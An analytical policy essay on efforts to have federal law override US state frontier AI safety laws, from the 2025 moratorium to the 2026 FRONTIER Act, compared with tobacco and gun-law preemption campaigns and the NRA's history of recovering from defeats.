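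Both accusations also overlook disagreement within the industry. Investors and think tanks have been more likely to call the dangers hypothetical, while the heads of some frontier laboratories have warned about them. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, OpenAI made an argument that fits neither accusation. It accepted that chemical, biological and nuclear risks deserved attention, then used their seriousness to argue that they were "best managed by the federal government" rather than by California.

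## Why opponents want federal law to override the states

When OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle catastrophic AI risks, Congress hadn't passed a frontier safety law and wasn't close to doing so. Opponents have since sought a federal law that would block state AI rules without replacing them, and some have moved toward one that would replace them with national rules. Both are forms of preemption, but they would leave developers with very different duties.

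### How a federal law displaces a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state laws it is displacing, and judges decide what the wording covers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compared possible wordings. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would cover almost any law that refers to AI. The wording in the federal law on spam email is much narrower, because it displaces only state laws that explicitly regulate the subject.

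In implied preemption, the statute has no such clause, and a court infers that the state law must give way. The court may find that a company can't obey both laws, that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or that federal rules cover the subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state law. Implied preemption is hard to use against frontier safety laws. Congress has enacted no comparable federal duties, so a state law has little to conflict with.

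It also matters whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. The deadlines would then depend on the type of law:

| Type of federal law | California | New York | A state with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day rule as a floor | 7 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
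| Seven-day rule as a ceiling | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | None | None | None |

A politician could describe either the second or the third row as an end to the patchwork, although the third is uniform only because nobody has to report anything.

### What a single win is worth

Suppose each of the 50 state legislatures has a 5 percent chance of passing a strict frontier law in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If opponents' lobbying halved the chance in every state, the overall chance would still be about 72 percent. A federal override would cut it to zero for as long as the override lasted.

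The real odds are different, since states copy each other and a developer could ignore a small one. But the example shows why winning most state fights isn't enough for opponents. A developer that trains one model for the whole country has to satisfy the strictest large state, so supporters need to win in only one large state.

Opponents would find it hard to get an override through Congress. Like any ordinary bill, it would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Once it passed, supporters of regulation would face the same obstacles to repealing it, which makes a federal law very valuable to whichever side writes it.

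Limited state expertise is one reason supporters of regulation might accept a national standard. Bullock, who works on catastrophic AI risks at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks state governments lack the expertise to run complex programs for out-of-state technology companies. The frontier AI law that Illinois's legislature passed in May 2026 requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and ban conflicts of interest.

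Bullock has a similar complaint about California's SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI complies with it by publishing a safety plan that describes its precautions only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand more, but a federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could.

Bullock would accept what he calls "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports only by enacting federal rules on the same subjects. So supporters and opponents of regulation could agree to override the states and still disagree about nearly everything the federal law should say.

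### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to override the states offered nothing in exchange. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, according to CFO Dive. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but its provisions must concern federal money. The Senate's version therefore tied the freeze to $500 million in new broadband funding, Reason reported.

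That solved a procedural problem but drew opposition from some Republicans. Axios (2025) reported that they valued their own states' AI rules and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the freeze would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy.

Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, agreed to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the all-night session on the bill. According to Inside Privacy, Blackburn then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and fellow Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the freeze.

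The 99–1 vote for that amendment overstates how united the opposition to the freeze was. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own proposal. Senators often vote with the winning side once the result is clear. The failed compromise is better evidence of what the critics wanted, and suggests that some would have accepted a shorter freeze with exemptions.

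Cantwell, too, left room for federal rules, saying in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the vote that removing the freeze on state rules would allow Congress to work on a national framework. The freeze that the Senate rejected included no federal protections to replace state rules, so the vote left open whether senators would accept one that did.

### The defense bill

In November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. President Trump endorsed the idea the next day. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" or China would catch up.

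The moratorium's backers had a new slogan but offered no standard with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it wasn't clear what the text of the moratorium would have been. The backers wanted the same ban as before, but now sought to put it into a bill that Congress had to pass. That might have spared them a separate vote on the ban, but it didn't address the concerns of senators who had worried about losing state protections.

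Opponents of the measure had also had time to prepare. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, up from 260 in June, and faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers sent their own letters. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but said Republicans were looking for another (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

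Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back". His account reverses the backlash explanation, since it has an attempt to block regulation producing organized supporters of it. Carson's group had an obvious interest in this account, and the rise from 260 state lawmakers to just over 290 is modest. The range of groups that wrote letters is somewhat better evidence for it.

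Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that the second preemption defeat could hurt the industry more than the first. The second defeat at least showed that the first wasn't an accident of the budget process.

### The executive order

Nine days after Scalise conceded, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also asked several agencies to look for ways to override state laws under powers they already had.

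This got around the previous defeat but did not overcome it. A president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the steps that followed, most of which were slow. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that only the Justice Department met its deadline, by creating the task force in January. By late June the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of onerous state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission couldn't begin work on a disclosure standard.

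The Federal Trade Commission was also months late. On July 1 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement arguing that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. In a policy statement, an agency explains how it interprets the law, and a judge may interpret it differently.

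The order's clearest success was in Colorado. In April xAI sued to stop the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. In May, before any judge had ruled on the constitutional arguments, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that, according to EPIC, removed many safety and testing requirements.

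The federal lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but Polis had already been asking Congress to override the law. Colorado's law also had little to do with frontier safety. Jung, a lawyer at the free-market think tank TechFreedom, pointed out that the department had relied on a private company to start the case. It would have a harder time suing on its own. Jung also noted that lawsuits can tackle only one law at a time. With dozens of state legislatures at work, that is nearly the same problem preemption was supposed to solve.

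### Offering something in return

In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, then drafted a bill that would displace state laws that conflicted with it. Cantwell, the other leader of that effort, and the Indiana Republican Todd Young were backing a bill that would put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of voluntary best practices. Jung thinks the Young–Cantwell bill could lead agencies to occupy the whole field and so implicitly preempt state laws. That seems doubtful as long as the practices stay voluntary. Still, Blackburn and Cantwell had both clearly been willing to consider a national standard.

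The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June went further. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who favored stricter oversight, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

The draft would have banned state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Independent auditors licensed by CAISI would have examined whether frontier companies were handling their risks adequately. CAISI would have received $100 million a year.

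This was the first version to answer the objection that had defeated the moratorium. It shortened the override from ten years to three and would have replaced state duties with federal ones. Obernolte had needed a Democratic partner and had to accept a set of rules to get one. This is fairly good evidence that one legislator learned, but weaker evidence that the companies did, since they might have preferred the moratorium if they could have had it.

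The wording of the override created a new problem. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls it "Federalization of State laws", and an accompanying document said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. The bill would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

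Bullock thought courts would read the override even more broadly. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but judges interpreting similar clauses have considered a state law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses and the ban in effect regulated them.

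The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A state might require chatbot operators to stop their products from encouraging children to hurt themselves. If an operator could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule on development. Bullock concluded that many child safety laws were at risk, although the draft expressly protected state rules on how people deploy and use AI.

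He was even more worried about laws that no state had written yet. An override passed in 2026 would have blocked new state rules on development through 2029, while the models kept improving. Carson called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and his group had already begun advertising against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the bill traded away state protections "for nothing in return". That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's audits and penalties, but it is fairer on child safety, which the draft did little to protect.

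Jung took Anthropic's request that courts read any preemption narrowly as a sign that the private sector was losing enthusiasm for preemption. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic is only one company and had already endorsed SB 53. But the draft did have critics among both Democrats and safety groups. Bullock called its safety provisions the best federal proposal so far, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written.

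### A narrower override and stricter duties

The same six House sponsors responded within seven weeks by introducing the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The new bill dropped the general ban on state rules for AI development. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

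The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's main targets. According to the summary, the bill would preserve laws protecting minors, laws that apply to everyone, and state rules on the deployment and use of AI. This is close to the one-to-one trade that Bullock had proposed. But the summary does not mention the three-year limit, so the narrower override may also be permanent.

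The federal duties are stricter than anything in SB 53. They apply in tiers, based on revenue and on what a developer has spent on AI over three years:

| Tier | Who it covers | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; yearly compliance audit |
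| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Each violation of the audit rules could cost a company $1 million a day, or about $30 million over a month, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

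In 2024, opponents argued that California was asking too much by requiring yearly audits and having the state judge whether risks were unreasonable. Two years later, the leading bill to override state laws, the FRONTIER Act, contained federal versions of both. In return, developers would get uniform rules and limits on emergency restrictions. The export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June had come with almost no warning. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe only by issuing an emergency order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

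Some critics of the June draft viewed the new bill more favorably. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and has remained there. It will expire with the current Congress in early January unless lawmakers pass it first.

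### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. If a state law required faster incident reports than the federal law but exempted more companies, a court could reasonably rule either way.

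A floor would give opponents much less than they have asked for. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and any state could add to the federal rules the following year. In the example of the 50 legislatures, the chance that at least one passed a stricter law would stay about the same.

Trump can veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will produce light regulation that both parties can accept. It could as easily produce no law at all, because Democrats might refuse to pass a bill that bars stricter state rules and Trump might refuse to sign one that allows them.

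In 2024, opponents could win by stopping a bill. Now that three states have frontier AI laws, opponents need Congress to pass a law that overrides them. If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force and states can pass more, which favors supporters of regulation.

### Tobacco and guns

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers digital privacy the closest precedent for the AI moratorium. States passed privacy laws because Congress hadn't. Republicans in particular asked Congress to override those laws, and disagreement over the override helped stop federal legislation. Two older campaigns, in which state legislatures overrode cities, got further.

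In the 1980s, many cities began restricting smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Tobacco companies responded by asking state legislatures for weaker laws that would also forbid cities to go further. Florida passed one in 1985. By the end of 1998, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 30 states had at least one law that kept local governments from setting stricter rules on smoking, tobacco advertising or sales to minors.

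The tobacco companies' reasons for seeking preemption are on record. In 1986 Raymond Pritchard, who ran the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, warned that the industry could lose just as decisively "in bits and pieces" at the local level as in a state capital or Washington. Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, wrote in 1994 that statewide preemption would move the battle from communities back to the legislatures, "where we are on stronger ground". Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995 that the industry's "first priority has always been to preempt the field", preferably at the federal level.

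Crawford had turned against the industry by then, so the Walls document is the better evidence. Walls was addressing colleagues and had no reason to make the strategy sound worse than it was. She and Crawford wanted to move the fight away from city councils, where the councilors' neighbors could outvote them, and neither described preemption as a way to spare restaurants from confusing rules.

Health groups eventually won back some local control, but slowly. Delaware restored its cities' power over smoking in 2002. The CDC found that the number of states overriding local smoking rules for workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009. These counts leave out advertising and sales, so they can't be subtracted from the 30. By 2009, some cities had been unable for two decades to pass rules that their residents may have wanted.

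The campaign to override local gun laws spread further. In June 1981 Morton Grove, a suburb of Chicago, banned the possession of handguns, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban the following year. Gun rights groups, led by the National Rifle Association (NRA), pressed state legislatures to bar other towns from doing the same. In 1979 seven states had overridden local gun laws in whole or in part. By 1989, 21 had, and by 2005 about 45 had.

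This looks like a strong case of backlash, since one suburb's ordinance helped prompt laws in states where no town had tried to ban handguns. But the ordinance may have sped up a campaign that was already coming, because seven states had acted before Morton Grove did and the NRA had become much more political in the late 1970s. Illinois itself didn't override most local handgun rules until 2013. In a rare reversal, Colorado repealed its override in 2021 after a mass shooting in Boulder.

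Gun groups have no archive of internal documents like the tobacco companies', and they have had less to hide. The NRA openly defends state preemption as protection from a patchwork of local rules. Opponents of state AI laws make almost the same argument, and both groups may mean it.

### Is a uniform rule more reasonable for AI?

The patchwork argument was weak for smoking, because a restaurant is in one city and doesn't have to follow the next city's rules. The argument is somewhat stronger for guns, because someone who leaves home carrying a gun legally can be breaking the law twenty minutes later in another jurisdiction.

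The argument for federal override is even stronger for frontier models, because California's testing rules also affect the version used in Ohio, where people can't vote for California's legislators. An Ohio legislator could fairly object to that even while agreeing with the rules. Residents of neighboring towns had no comparable complaint about local bans on smoking in restaurants.

But companies can comply with a patchwork of state laws fairly easily as long as the laws overlap and don't conflict. So far the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have similar disclosure duties, and the June draft copied some provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Duplicate paperwork does cost money, but little compared with training a model.

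The case for one national rule also doesn't establish how strict that rule should be. A national market is as good an argument for the FRONTIER Act's audits as for a16z's short list of disclosures, and it doesn't support a moratorium on state laws with no federal rule to replace them. The tobacco companies asked for state laws that were weaker than the local ones they replaced. A developer that wanted only uniformity would support a federal law about as strict as the strictest state's, so its response to the FRONTIER Act or its successor is a reasonable test of whether uniformity is all it wants.

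Another difference favors supporters of AI regulation. State legislatures were receptive to tobacco companies, but Congress has so far not been receptive to opponents of AI regulation. They failed there twice in 2025, and came closer in 2026 only with a bill that included much of what they had fought in California.

A federal ceiling would keep states from trying stricter rules and learning from each other's results. Restaurant owners had predicted that smoking bans would ruin them, but some cities passed bans anyway, and the sales figures mostly showed otherwise. If New York's faster reporting deadline proves useless or expensive, other states can learn that from New York. If the ceiling were too low, raising it could take a long time, judging by the tobacco record. The three-year limit in the June draft would at least have forced Congress to reconsider the ceiling.

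## Do defeats weaken opponents or rebuild them? The record on gun laws

AI companies and their allies have so far recovered quickly from every loss, but that record covers less than three years. Opponents of gun control lost major fights in Congress in 1968 and again in 1993 and 1994, so there are decades of evidence about what they did next. They recovered both times, but it took them ten years or more. They also had a large membership that stayed together between fights, which the AI industry mostly lacks.

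### From the Gun Control Act to the revolt at Cincinnati

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, a few months after gunmen killed Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy. In *Disarmed*, Goss (2006) credits the act's passage to an unprecedented national organizing effort that followed the killings. The act banned handgun sales across state lines, required licensed dealers to keep records, and forbade them to sell to minors, drug addicts and other high-risk buyers.

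The National Rifle Association (NRA), which then mostly served hunters and target shooters, took the loss calmly. It had already helped keep a national gun registry out of the act, according to The Week's *The surprising history of the NRA*. Franklin Orth, its top officer, wrote that the law seemed to be one "the sportsmen of America can live with", according to *How gun rights radicals took over the NRA*, a Washington Post history reprinted in the Illawarra Mercury.

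Many members became angry only later, when the government enforced gun laws against people like them. In 1971 federal agents shot and paralyzed Kenyon Ballew, a longtime NRA member, during a gun raid on his Maryland home. A year later the government set up a separate agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), to enforce the gun laws. Gun owners who had paid no attention to a rule about dealers' paperwork could now imagine agents raiding their own homes.

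NRA members turned on their own leaders first. The Firearms Coalition, a gun rights group later run by the son of one of the rebels, describes a "decade of bad news" and an NRA in retreat. The leaders were planning to move the headquarters from Washington to Colorado, away from politics. American Rifleman's *Cincinnati '77* (2019), the NRA's own account, says about 1,100 voting members stayed through the night at the annual meeting in Cincinnati in May 1977 and replaced the leaders. The new chief, Harlon Carter, promised "no compromise" on gun laws. Membership tripled over the next few years.

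The 1968 act was only one cause of the revolt nine years later. The Ballew raid and the NRA's planned move were also major causes. The rebels could succeed because the NRA already had voting members, an annual meeting and a way to remove its officers. A super PAC that depends on a few donors has none of these.

### A partial rollback and two new defeats

The new leaders wanted to undo the 1968 act and abolish the ATF. They endorsed Ronald Reagan for president in 1980 and lobbied for years. They partly succeeded in 1986, when Congress passed the Firearm Owners' Protection Act. According to UConn's *Firearms Legislation* (2025), the new law limited the ATF's inspections, prohibited a national registry of dealers' records and let dealers sell at gun shows. But the ATF survived, a late amendment tightened the rules on machine guns, and Goss found that the core of the 1968 act remained largely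 unchanged.

The NRA then seems to have lost momentum, because the Washington Post history describes a comeback in the early 1990s and partly credits it to the Brady bill, which proposed a background check and a seven-day wait for gun buyers. At the NRA's 1991 meeting, one of its vice presidents told a cheering crowd that they were seeing "the NRA on the way back". Congress didn't pass the Brady Act until 1993, so the revival began while the law was only a proposal.

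In *A Culmination and a Crossroads* (2021), the political scientist Lacombe argues that an organization that mobilizes members by warning them of danger has a harder time after it wins, because the danger seems smaller, whereas a defeat shows that its warnings were right. Lacombe writes that the NRA thrived after the 1968 act and again after the laws of 1993 and 1994, citing these laws as evidence that gun ownership needed defending.

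The 1994 law, which banned many semiautomatic rifles as "assault weapons", was part of a crime bill. The bill survived a procedural challenge in the Senate only because six Republicans broke with their party, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Political Perception and Reality of the Gun Rights Issue* (2021). The NRA's recovery from this loss had limits, because an organization can energize its members while losing sympathy among the larger group it claims to represent. In a poll that the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported a month after the Oklahoma City bombing, 47 percent of gun owners said they generally agreed with the NRA, well below the figure for 1989. The bombing, by an anti-government extremist, may explain some of the drop.

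### Outlasting the assault weapons ban

The ban was set to expire after ten years. The NRA persuaded the House to vote for repeal in 1996, but the repeal never became law. After that, the NRA could still end the ban by preventing its renewal.

Cities had begun suing gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, and the NRA also wanted Congress to pass a law blocking such suits. The House passed a bill to do this in 2003. In March 2004, Senate Democrats attached two amendments to it, one renewing the assault weapons ban and one requiring background checks on all buyers at gun shows. The NRA then urged senators to kill the bill, which they did by 90 votes to 8, according to CBS News' *Dems Win Shootout On Gun Bill*. The group preferred to go without protection from lawsuits for the time being rather than accept the ban for another decade.

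Three days later, the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, published its plan in *Senate Sinks Lawsuit Bill* (2004). The NRA would "regroup", tell its four million members how each senator had voted, and try again that year or after the elections. The assault weapons ban expired in September. NRA-ILA (2005) counted four more pro-gun votes in the Senate after the November elections.

The four new senators' votes could have been enough to defeat both amendments. The amendment to renew the ban had passed by 52 to 47 and the one on gun shows by 53 to 46. If all four had replaced senators who supported both, the votes would have been 48 to 51 and 49 to 50. But some of the four may have replaced senators who already sided with the NRA, and the Republicans gained seats that year for many reasons besides guns.

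President Bush signed the gun industry's protection from lawsuits into law in October 2005. Cox, the head of the NRA's lobbying arm, wrote in *Political Report* (2006) that the campaign for it had lasted through three congressional and two presidential election cycles. The law was still in force twenty years later, according to the NRA magazine article *Victories & Challenges As The Protection Of Lawful Commerce In Arms Act* (America's 1st Freedom, 2026).

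### Why one side kept its growth

Gun control groups also grew during these fights, but they found it harder to keep going afterward. Laschever and Meyer studied this difference in 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. They used news accounts, government records, opinion polls and data on the groups' organizational capacity to compare how each side grew and declined as policy fights and high-profile shootings came and went. They measured publicity with New York Times coverage and money with tax returns, according to their summary for general readers, *Three reasons the U.S. hasn't passed more gun regulations* (Good Authority, 2021).

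Both sides grew during policy fights and after shootings, but gun rights groups, which had steadier revenue, sustained their growth longer. On average, gun control groups took in less than a tenth as much money as gun rights groups. The NRA consistently received about 90 percent of its side's publicity. The leading gun control group, now called Brady, received only about half of its side's and shared the lead with a changing set of other groups. New gun control groups formed after school shootings such as Columbine and Sandy Hook, while older ones merged or disappeared as public interest faded.

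Laschever and Meyer found that two opposing movements can grow together and still shrink at very different rates. This corrects a theory that Meyer and Staggenborg had helped to develop, in which each side's success provokes the other, so the two movements should grow and shrink roughly together.

Suppose two movements each start with 100 active organizers and gain 50 more in every fight. One has enough income to keep 40 of each 50 until the next fight, while the other can keep only 10. After five fights, the first has 300 organizers and the second has 150, although both gained the same number in each fight.

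Money also lets a group choose when to fight. Laschever and Meyer note that the NRA usually says little after a mass shooting and waits for public anger to fade, while gun control groups have to act before it does. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* describes research by Michael Luca and colleagues finding that Republican legislatures often loosened gun laws after mass shootings.

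However, the finding about revenue depends heavily on one organization, the NRA. Besides steady income, it had loyal members and, from about 1980, an alliance with the Republican Party. Any of these could have helped it last, and comparing only two movements can't separate their effects very well.

### What keeps gun owners active

Goss put the NRA's membership at about 4 million in 2004 and estimated that all gun control groups together had at most 268,000 members, or 7 percent as many, even though most Americans favored stricter gun laws. Goss found little evidence for the usual explanation, that gun owners care more. In a 1987 poll, 9 percent of people said they cared enough about passing gun control to take part in a movement, and 10 percent said the same about opposing it. In a 1996 survey, though, gun rights supporters were about twice as likely to have acted on their views, such as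 by joining a group or writing to Congress. Goss concluded that the two sides differed more in organization than in passion.

The NRA built its organization around shooting long before it became a political force. In the early twentieth century, a federal board gave surplus guns to clubs that the NRA sponsored, and between the world wars the government sold 200,000 rifles to its members at cost, according to *The Rise of the NRA*. In Time's *Leading the Call to Arms*, a former officer of a Cincinnati gun club said that people who like guns join a gun club, just as people who like cars join a car club. Olson thought private benefits like these could hold a large group together. People joined to shoot, and the NRA could then ask them to write to Congress.

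Lacombe argues that the NRA also taught its members to see gun ownership as part of who they were. *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017) summarizes the research, for which Lacombe read every editorial in the NRA's main magazine from 1930 to 2008 and letters about gun control in four newspapers from the same years. Nearly three-quarters of the editorials presented gun laws as an attack on gun owners' identity, and few relied on technical arguments about crime. Nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used similar language, describing gun owners as patriotic and their critics as elitists, and the letters' themes changed as the editorials did. Letters from supporters of gun control showed little sign of a shared identity.

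The resemblance could also exist because the NRA borrowed its members' language or because both responded to the same events. Survey evidence strengthens Lacombe's argument. Lacombe and Howat found that how strongly people identified as gun owners predicted whether they acted against gun regulation, independently of whether they owned a gun. This identity was stronger among people who had contact with the NRA or took part in social activities involving guns.

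Goss also blames gun control leaders for treating the issue as crime policy for experts and aiming for national laws, when smaller local campaigns might have brought in more people. Leicht advises AI safety groups to stay narrow and avoid building a mass movement, which is close to the strategy that Goss thinks kept gun control weak. Leicht could reply that gun policy changes slowly enough for a mass movement to keep up, while frontier AI policy does not.

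### When the losing side caught up

Defeat can mobilize supporters of regulation too. Goss and Lacombe, in *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?*, examined about 4,400 letters on gun laws that four newspapers published between 1980 and 2019. Until the mid-2000s, pro-gun letters outnumbered those in favor of regulation by two or three to one. By about 2010 the ratio had reversed. Attention also fell less between shootings in later years. The newspapers published an average of 19 letters on gun laws a year in the three quietest years of the 1980s, and 104 a year in the three quietest years of the 2010s.

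Surveys show the same shift. In 1996, 6.9 percent of people with pro-gun views had contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 4 percent of those who favored control. In 2018 the figures were 6.3 and 7.9 percent. (The 1996 survey asked about the past five years and the 2018 survey about the past twelve months, so only the gap between the two sides is comparable.)

Goss and Lacombe attribute the change to frequent mass shootings, looser state gun laws and growing partisan polarization. In 2022 Congress passed its first significant new gun law in nearly thirty years. By then the NRA had declared bankruptcy and fired more than 200 employees amid a dispute over its management. Its problems were mostly internal and followed a long run of victories. Many other gun rights groups have taken over parts of its role, according to Stanford Law School's *Guns, Money, and Mass Shootings*.

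### Money without members

Opponents of AI regulation have the money to last, because the companies and investors funding them can replace what they spend as long as the industry does well. But this funding has a short history, since Leading the Future has existed for less than a year and a half, whereas the NRA has collected dues for generations.

Defeat also affects donors and members differently. In the earlier example of five developers, the largest got back $1.50 for every dollar it spent on a campaign that changed a law's chances by 30 percentage points. If the developer learned from a defeat that the same campaign would change the chances by only 5 points, its return would fall to 25 cents. It should then stop paying unless its stake had quadrupled, which could happen in an industry growing this fast. But someone who joined the NRA for the magazine and the shooting still has both after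 Congress passes a gun law, and has a new reason to renew.

Members can also vote. Laschever and Meyer point out that the NRA could threaten a Republican incumbent with a serious primary challenge. Leading the Future can pay for a challenger's advertising, but it has no bloc of voters. Millions of people use AI products, but this has not given them a common identity or a reason to defend the developers.

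Still, a rich donor can give a movement some of the staying power it would otherwise get from members. Gun control groups came to depend less on the public mood after the billionaire Mike Bloomberg began supporting them, and in the 2018 midterms two of them outspent the NRA for the first time. AI companies could sustain a campaign in the same way, but only while a few people are willing to fund it.

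Companies may be more willing to compromise than the NRA, because they have no members to punish them for a deal and can estimate what it would cost. NRA members removed leaders they considered soft, and the NRA later killed its own bill rather than accept a renewed ban. The change in Congress from a ten-year moratorium to a bill with federal audits is consistent with this, but legislators wrote that bill and had their own reasons to compromise.

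### Open-source developers and founders

Open-source developers are the most likely exception. Many of them build and alter models in their own time and believe strongly in the freedom to publish their work. A law that held them responsible for what others did with their models would affect something they do themselves, much as a gun law affects a gun owner. But they have no national organization with millions of members, and they didn't all object to SB 1047 for the same reasons.

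Researchers could adapt Lacombe and Howat's survey to measure this group's political potential. They would ask programmers how important open-source work is to their identity, then check whether the answers predict who contacts a legislator, even among people who have never published a model. If they do, someone could organize the group around that identity.

Start-up founders are better organized but fewer. Y Combinator gives them money, training and contacts, much as the NRA gives its members private benefits, and it rallied many of them against SB 1047. But legislators can remove much of the founders' grievance by exempting them. Most founders will never have to file anything under SB 53 because of its revenue threshold. It is harder to write a background check law that spares ordinary gun buyers. If founders keep campaigning against laws that exempt them, "Little Tech" has probably become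 part of how they see themselves, as well as a slogan.

Supporters of AI regulation may have easier access to members than its opponents do. California's labor federation and several parents' groups backed SB 53, and these groups have either large memberships or everyday causes that can attract members. Their members joined because of wages or their children, just as NRA members joined to shoot. It is uncertain whether they would act on something as remote from daily life as a frontier developer's safety plan.

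### What to expect after a lost fight

If the gun record is a guide, a strict federal law on frontier AI would not end the opposition. Opponents would probably accept parts of it at first, become angrier once an agency began to enforce it, and return when Congress was friendlier to them. They would be more likely to undo particular provisions than to repeal the whole law. Because they have no members, they should find it harder to stay active in years when no bill threatens them. An early sign of whether they can will be whether the same donors give again after the industry's losses in the November 2026 elections, before the next serious bill appears.

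This forecast should not be relied on heavily, for several reasons. The NRA was almost a century old in 1968, and its members believed they were defending a constitutional right. Its later victories also owed much to the Republican Party's rise. And people study the NRA partly because it recovered, while opponents who lose and give up attract little attention. Goss complains of the same bias in research on movements, which has mostly examined those that happened and neglected those that didn't.

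Time also matters more in AI policy than in gun policy. The NRA could wait ten years for the assault weapons ban to expire because the rifles people wanted to buy in 2004 were much like those of 1994. An AI developer that waited ten years for a better law would have to build many generations of models under the existing one, so it has a much stronger reason to seek changes early or adapt to the rules.

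## Can opponents undo a law after it has passed?

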